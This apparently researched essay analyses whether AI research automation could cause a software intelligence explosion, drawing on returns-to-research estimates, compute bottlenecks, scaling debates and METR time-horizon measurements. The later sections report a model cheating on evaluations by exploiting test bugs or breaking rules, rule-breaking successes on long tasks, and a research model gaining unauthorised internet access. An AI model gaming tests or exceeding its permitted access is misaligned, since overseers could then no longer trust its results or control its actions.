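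Some ideas are hardly worth testing on small models. Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, even if somebody had thought of it in 2019. Experiments therefore need a lot of computation, which helps explain why most of Anthropic's computing goes to research and development. This makes it hard to say how much of past progress came from talented researchers and how much from their chips. The answer matters a great deal for predicting what happens if AI takes over the research.

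### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Refinements can probably continue, at least the familiar kinds. The number of AI researchers has grown enormously since 2012. If ideas had stayed equally easy to find, doubling the number of researchers should have roughly doubled the rate at which models became more efficient. Studies of software progress show no clear speed-up on that scale, so each researcher seems to contribute less than before. This evidence is indirect, because many of the studies fitted formulas that assume a steady rate of progress.

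In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants' own inventions, which mostly came later in the contest, sped up training much less than the techniques they borrowed. No architectural change since the transformer was introduced in 2017 seems to have mattered as much.

But big new ideas still turn up. Reasoning training arrived seven years after the transformer, and Epoch AI found that it was just as large an improvement on some tests.

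Larger training runs can also make good ideas easier to find. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. With today's computing power, a good transformer would be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient. Researchers could hardly miss an advantage that large, but they might well have overlooked it in the small experiments of 2010. On this view, each increase in computing power lets researchers find a new set of refinements, so a slowdown in hardware after 2028 would also slow the discovery of new methods.

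### The feedback argument

If AI systems could do AI research, better software would mean better or more researchers, who could then improve the software again. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop keeps accelerating AI progress without needing more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that such progress could be especially rapid because it wouldn't have to wait for factories.

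A trained model is easy to copy. Forethought therefore expects that soon after AI systems can do a researcher's whole job, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Even if each chip could run only one copy, that would be about 1.7 million automated researchers working day and night.

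This would speed up research at first, but whether the speed-up keeps growing depends on the returns to research effort, r. Each doubling of cumulative effort, meaning all the research ever done on AI software, multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Efficiency therefore doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that the amount of research done each month rises in proportion to software efficiency. Say the first doubling of cumulative effort takes 12 months. The second doubling needs twice as much work as the first, because the total to be doubled is now twice as large. How long it takes depends on how much the software has improved:

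- If r = 2, efficiency has quadrupled. Twice the work at four times the speed takes half as long, or 6 months.
- If r = 1, efficiency has doubled, so the second doubling also takes 12 months.
- If r = 0.5, efficiency has risen only 1.41-fold, so the second doubling takes 17 months.

The same thing happens at every later step:

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling of effort | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
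| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Third | 24 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 12 months | 1.5 months |
| Efficiency after all four | 4× | 16× | 256× |

With r = 2, the waits add up to no more than 24 months, however many doublings there are. Efficiency would therefore become infinite within two years, so in practice some limit left out of the calculation would stop it before then. With r = 0.5, progress never stops but keeps slowing. The first doubling of efficiency takes about 29 months and the next takes 58. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also puts the threshold at r = 1, with progress accelerating above it and gradually slowing below it.

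Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates such a loop, also with computing power held fixed. Its results depend on r and on how much faster research becomes when the automated researchers first start work. A large initial speed-up could produce years of progress in a short time even if r were below 1.

### How large is r?

Nobody knows whether AI improving AI would lead to explosive progress or gradually stall. According to Ho, published estimates fall on both sides of 1, the threshold between these outcomes, so the historical evidence supports either one.

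To estimate r, researchers compare the past growth of efficiency with the past growth of research effort, and both are uncertain. If both grow steadily, r is the logarithm of the yearly growth in efficiency divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effort. Here is what that gives for two possible growth rates of effort:

| Software progress per year | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort quadruples each year |
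|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (small experiments) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3× (2024 study) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Doubling is a made-up figure for the growth in research labour. Quadrupling roughly matches the growth of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 and 2025, so it would be the better choice if most research effort consisted of running experiments. Choosing one figure over the other can move r across the threshold even when the measured progress is the same.

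Most existing estimates of r assume that software progress was threefold a year. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's report on the explosion argument, pointed out that this was probably too low. Ho agrees and thinks a higher rate would raise the estimates considerably. Even so, the evidence left Ho thinking an explosion was less likely than before, because of an objection that these estimates don't account for.

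### Refinements that need bigger training runs

Much of the measured progress seems to come from a few refinements whose advantage grew as training runs got larger. An explosion in AI progress driven by software alone could not rely on larger training runs to increase that advantage.

Forethought estimated how much this matters, using figures from an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025. With training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of the gain would have come from the switch to the transformer. Taken at face value, the slower rate nearly halves any estimate of r based on the faster one.

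Automated researchers might get around the problem by finding refinements that save a great deal of compute at today's scale, or a very large number of small ones. Ho suspects that both are hard, since people would otherwise have found them already, but a much more capable researcher might still succeed. Better data could also help, because improvements in data may depend less on the size of the training run. Perhaps AI systems could keep improving just by building better RL environments, though that gets harder once the data are better than anything people can produce.

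Scale-dependence can even be an argument for an explosion. If each level of compute has its own set of refinements, past progress is a poor guide to how many remain. Forethought suggests that if an explosion starts when training runs have reached 10³² FLOP, there might be many refinements to find that were out of reach at 10²⁷. That is possible, but it is no particular reason to expect an explosion soon.

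### Experiments need compute

More researchers don't help much if they are all waiting for the same chips. Economists have a standard formula for this kind of situation. With equal weight on both inputs, it is

pace = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is the amount of research labour and K the computing power for experiments, both compared with today's. The constant ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is negative, adding labour alone runs into a ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case with ρ = −0.2, in which the ceiling is about 30 times today's pace. With K fixed at 1, the formula gives:

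| Research labour | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|
| 10× | 2.8× |
| 1,000× | 10× |
| 1 million× | 24× |
| Unlimited | 32× |

A thousand times as many researchers would make progress only ten times faster. But a ceiling of 30 is still very high, since a year of today's progress would take 12 days at that speed. The ceiling also depends heavily on ρ. It would be about 1,000 if ρ were −0.1, and only 4 if ρ were −0.5. Ho lists the strength of compute bottlenecks among the big open questions about software progress.

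One reply is that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a new method reaches the same result with a tenth of the compute, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments of that size. This works well for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but it doesn't help with tests at the full scale of the best models, which by definition take about as much compute as the developer can gather. The objection therefore seems strongest for refinements that help only in large runs.

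### Work that divides badly

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, raised a different problem in July 2026. A company that doubles its workers and machines can make at least twice as many cars, but two research teams that make the same discovery produce no more than one would. Extra researchers speed up progress only if somebody can split the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

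Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to think of improvements, install them, test them and start again. AI research has similar steps that must come one after another. If a training run takes a month and each experiment builds on the result of the last, a laboratory can complete 12 rounds a year. A million researchers can run more series of experiments side by side, but only faster chips or better methods would shorten each series.

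The standard models ignore this and assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor. Trammell adds a third quantity to them, called parallelization technology, which covers whatever lets more researchers work usefully at once. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is an example. What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how fast this technology improves:

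- If it keeps pace with the number of effective researchers, the usual forecast still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, AI progress becomes faster but doesn't keep accelerating.

So an r above 1 may not be enough for an explosion, although an r below 1 still rules one out in Trammell's model.

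Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment records. Trammell expects this to greatly raise the limit on how many can work together, but only once. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers might eventually be able to train AI teams whose members think more differently from one another than the members of human teams do.

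The objection also applies only to the number of researchers. If each AI researcher gets better at choosing which experiments to run, progress can speed up without extra copies. Trammell acknowledges this and doesn't claim that the constraint will necessarily prevent or even delay an explosion.

Researchers should be able to measure how badly the work divides among AI agents. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents start to repeat each other's work. In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill had already called for more experiments because the debate rested on shakier data and assumptions than most people realized.

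### What AI contributed in 2026

Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about where the use of AI in research was heading, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. Some saw it as a sign that full automation was on the way, and others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Since then, AI has clearly come to do much more of the research work.

OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling about every month by October 2026, according to Epoch AI. To see what such agents helped people finish, Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa of Epoch AI studied contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of working days on which someone merged code that represented a very high amount of effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. That is a large increase in output, but more code doesn't necessarily mean better models.

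Google DeepMind saw a similar gap between automation and research speed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

A few weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite. In an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means that AI systems help people design, train and debug the next models, which is a much weaker claim than saying that AI improves itself without human help.

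Both statements could be true, because help with part of a job can be valuable without changing the overall pace much. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project and AI makes the coding three times as fast. The whole project then takes 80% as long, so research goes 1.25 times as fast. If the next round of improvements is 25% harder to find, progress stays on its old trend. AI would be a major factor in the gains, since progress would have slowed without it, but progress would not accelerate.

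The timing and the measure differ too. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so most of them probably came out after the assessment of Argon. Kavukcuoglu was also talking partly about a faster release schedule, and a company can release new versions more often without its best model improving any faster. But Faisal reports that he credited AI's help with gains in quality too, which is harder to reconcile with the October finding. An interview is weaker evidence than a written assessment, though Google wrote the assessment itself.

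The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from a METR study of Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the team's findings that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one, which means AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

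The doubling is far from certain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the tests, and the figure fell to 1.4-fold when the team included other companies' models. That lower figure is easier to reconcile with Google's result. Many of the tasks also have clear right answers, and reinforcement learning improves performance most on tasks of that kind. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers.

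Two weeks later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's results show the company has already crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that study, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the results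 similarly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

The speedup compounds if and only if r is above 1 and the bottlenecks are weak, and a single doubling of the pace can't show whether those conditions hold. Good coding agents could double the pace once and leave it there, like the jump to a new level in Trammell's model. They could also start a loop in which each generation of models speeds up work on the next. The two cases would look much alike in the first year. If the pace kept rising over the next few generations of models while the growth rate of computing power did not, that would point to a loop.

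## If the inputs keep growing, will AI keep getting more capable?

Faster research matters only if better inputs still produce better models. The usual argument that they will depends on two claims: that a model's loss falls predictably as its inputs grow, and that useful abilities improve as the loss falls. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) call the first claim the weak version of the scaling hypothesis. The strong version adds that new abilities appear unexpectedly as inputs grow. They argue that experiments could disprove the weak version but not the strong one, because the strong one doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when.

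### From lower loss to new abilities

The corrected Chinchilla constants show how slowly loss falls. Here is what they predict if a developer splits the extra compute equally between model size and text:

| Training compute | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 1.974 | |
| 10 times as much | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 100 times | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 times | 1.863 | 0.023 |

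Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor of 1.817, so each equal fall in loss requires a larger multiple of compute than the last. The first fall of 0.053 takes 10 times Chinchilla's compute, and a second fall of the same size takes about 50 times as much as that. A third such fall is impossible because it would take the loss just below the floor.

A small drop in loss can reflect a large gain in usefulness, because the loss is an average over all tokens and few of them depend on hard reasoning. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a difficult problem, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average loss falls by only about 0.002.

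Steady gains in test scores can also depend on exponential growth in inputs. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the training compute raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that scored 20% would reach about 36% with ten times the compute, 55% with a hundred times and 73% with a thousand times. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years, but if it only doubles each year, it takes 3.3 years.

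Some abilities appear suddenly because a long task fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step task only 1% of the time. Its success rate rises to 12% at 90% accuracy per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Gradual improvement in the steps can look like a jump to someone who checks only the finished work. Developers can't use the loss formula to predict when a particular task will become practical.

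In the early years, lower loss and better results clearly went together. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that GPT-3's text not only scored better than GPT-2's but also read better. An essay in Fortune (2025) objected that predicting words isn't the same as deep comprehension. It also stressed that scaling laws are only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip production, arguably began to do a decade ago.

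### The warnings about scaling

The best-known warning came from Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. He called the 2010s the age of scaling and said that researchers were now looking for the next thing. But he added, "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." *Is AI progress slowing down?*, which quotes the remark, argues that it is too early to declare model scaling dead.

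A year later, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever dated the age of scaling to 2020–2025 and predicted a new age of research from 2026. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI can do. He was puzzled that models did so well on tests and so much worse in practice, and suspected that they generalised poorly, perhaps because of reinforcement learning. He also thought that reinforcement learning used a lot of compute for relatively little learning.

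Sara Hooker, who used to lead the AI company Cohere's research lab, asked in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) whether bigger is always better. In her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict performance on real tasks. She expects more of the gains to come from inference compute and synthetic data.

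Hooker's main evidence is that small models now often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters does better than Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 beats BLOOM with 4.5% as many parameters. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* notes that she found the same pattern in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

These comparisons make the saving look larger than it is, because they count parameters rather than compute. The small Llama model trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Llama used about a fifth of Falcon's training compute by the formula C ≈ 6ND, though it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. The examples also involve matching older models, where better methods and data help most, so they are little evidence of how to build a model that beats all the others.

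### What happened next

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was a good test of larger-scale pre-training because it had no reasoning training. It performed best among the models that Mertens and colleagues studied, but worse than predicted from its compute. Six months later, GPT-5, a smaller model with more post-training, did better with less training compute. This fits the warnings well. It shows that improving a model in 2025 took less compute with reasoning training than with larger pre-training runs, though larger runs may still have helped.

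In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that much more reinforcement learning might suddenly make AI much better at programming. By August 2025, progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but there had been no very large jumps.

The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, and it reached 166 after two years. If it had risen by 6 points a year, the rate Epoch AI found for models without reasoning training, it would have reached only about 149 by then.

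The 6 points are also evidence that progress outside reasoning training continued. That figure may be too low, because developers were putting their best work into reasoning models.

But a point on the index may not always represent the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. Reasoning models are ahead on any reasonable scale, but the claim that progress more than doubled in speed depends on using this index.

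Mathematics provides evidence that doesn't depend on a scale. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The best known of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

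*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released in October. OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of the 4,000 major open problems it tried, and 63% of those results were full solutions. Most of the results came from general arguments rather than lucky searches, and only 21% were counterexamples. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14, which is normal in research mathematics.

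AI progress didn't stall, although many people had taken the warnings to mean it would. The claim that systems trained to predict words can't solve new problems is also hard to defend. But Sutskever's own remark about scaling the right thing holds up well, because developers made much of this progress by scaling reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. Hooker was right that training compute alone is a poor guide to performance, as GPT-5 showed.

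Sutskever's prediction about a hundredfold increase remains untested, because at fivefold growth a year, training compute won't reach 100 times its November 2025 level until about the end of 2028. Results in mathematics don't settle his doubts about generalisation either, since mathematical answers are unusually easy to check.

### Is inference compute a fourth driver?

Some of the gains from reasoning models come from longer thinking, which uses more inference compute. Inference compute makes more sense as another use of hardware than as a fourth driver, because it runs on the same kinds of chip as training and competes with training for them. Reasoning training, a refinement of deep learning methods, made it much more valuable.

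Unlike training compute, inference compute is something a developer can concentrate on a few hard problems. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's mathematical results took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100–1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, trying all 4,000 problems cost $0.4–4 million, or about $1,000–11,000 per result. That is cheap for an answer that mathematicians had failed to find.

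Leaving out the compute used for inference makes software progress look faster than it is. If a model scores higher by reasoning for longer, a study that counts only training compute will attribute the gain to better software.

A given level of performance is also getting cheaper. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. On some tests, it falls much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a 750-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year.

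If prices fall 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 next year and $6 the year after. The performance per dollar of AI chips improves only about 1.5-fold a year. The remaining factor of almost nine probably comes mostly from smaller or better-trained models and more efficient ways of running them. Lower prices make existing abilities much more widely available and let developers afford more attempts or longer reasoning on hard problems. They don't by themselves show that the best models are improving at the same rate.

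### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizon translates test results into hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Experts attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI models then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

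P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

P is a model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person would take, and the model itself usually finishes several times faster.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these results for models released in the six months to April 2026:

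| Model | Tasks at 50% success | Tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

In 2023, GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of under four minutes, meaning it had about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert that long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days when the trend is measured from 2023.

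By then the tests were becoming too easy for the best models. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest, and it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, by exploiting bugs in the tests or breaking the rules, more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. The model's estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if these attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were ignored and over 270 hours if they were counted as successes, and METR didn't trust any of these estimates.

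Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks for their November update. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This is faster than even well-informed observers expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this forecast was much too low, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains.

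The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in estimates of how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A consistent error in those estimates could still make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

Multiplying task length by ten doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early growth in horizons took less improvement than the chart suggests.

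### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues used time horizons to estimate the effect of a slowdown in computing. Their model has two parts:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute.
2. Software improves through experiments, and the limit on experiments is computing power rather than the number of researchers.

Horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Under the model, this implies that the growth rate of horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth, because developers have less compute than they otherwise would for both training runs and the experiments that improve their software.

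To test this, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family share the same training methods. On a chart with logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope of about 0.45 for both families. At that slope, ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The lines levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute, though less so after a correction for how well each model balanced size and data.

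They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI would then complete one-month tasks half of the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% success, the delay would be seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the levelling off in the data is real, the delays are much longer. For one-week tasks at 50% success, the delay rises from two years to seven.

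So far, progress has been faster than this forecast. GPT-5's horizon was about 2.3 hours in August 2025, and doubling every seven months would have brought horizons to 40 hours around the start of 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached about that length more than a year earlier. But compute growth hasn't slowed yet, so the central prediction remains untested. The forecast could turn out to be too pessimistic, mainly because the model rules out a software intelligence explosion.

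### Problems that more chips won't solve

Test results still overstate what AI can do at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work to do. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

The companies' own data also support this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

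One reason for the gap is that METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the result, while real work often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. A two-hour task is one that takes a new employee or freelancer two hours, and someone who already knows the project might be much quicker. Some of the apparent successes also broke the rules, including at least 16% of those on tasks longer than eight hours, according to a METR report cited by Metavert.

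There is also some evidence of improvement outside tests. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training program run faster with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This was a small pilot, and a program's speed is easy to measure, so the gain on vaguer research problems could be quite different.

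Models are weaker where success is hard to define. METR asked some of them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But this kind of judgement is improving. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

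AI progress is uneven even across subjects with checkable answers. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index, but 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A model's abilities seem to depend a good deal on what its developer trains it to do, so extra computation may not help much with work for which nobody has built good training tasks. Better judgement might require new ways of scoring answers, or methods that generalise better from existing tasks.

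Developers can also choose to slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The two pauses add up to less than a month, so they probably had little effect on the long-term trend.

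Longer delays are possible. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The length of tasks that AI can complete currently doubles every 3.6 months, so 90 days is most of one doubling.

If AI companies stopped releasing their strongest models, public test scores could level off while the companies' internal models kept improving. In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were discussing whether to keep future ones for internal use.
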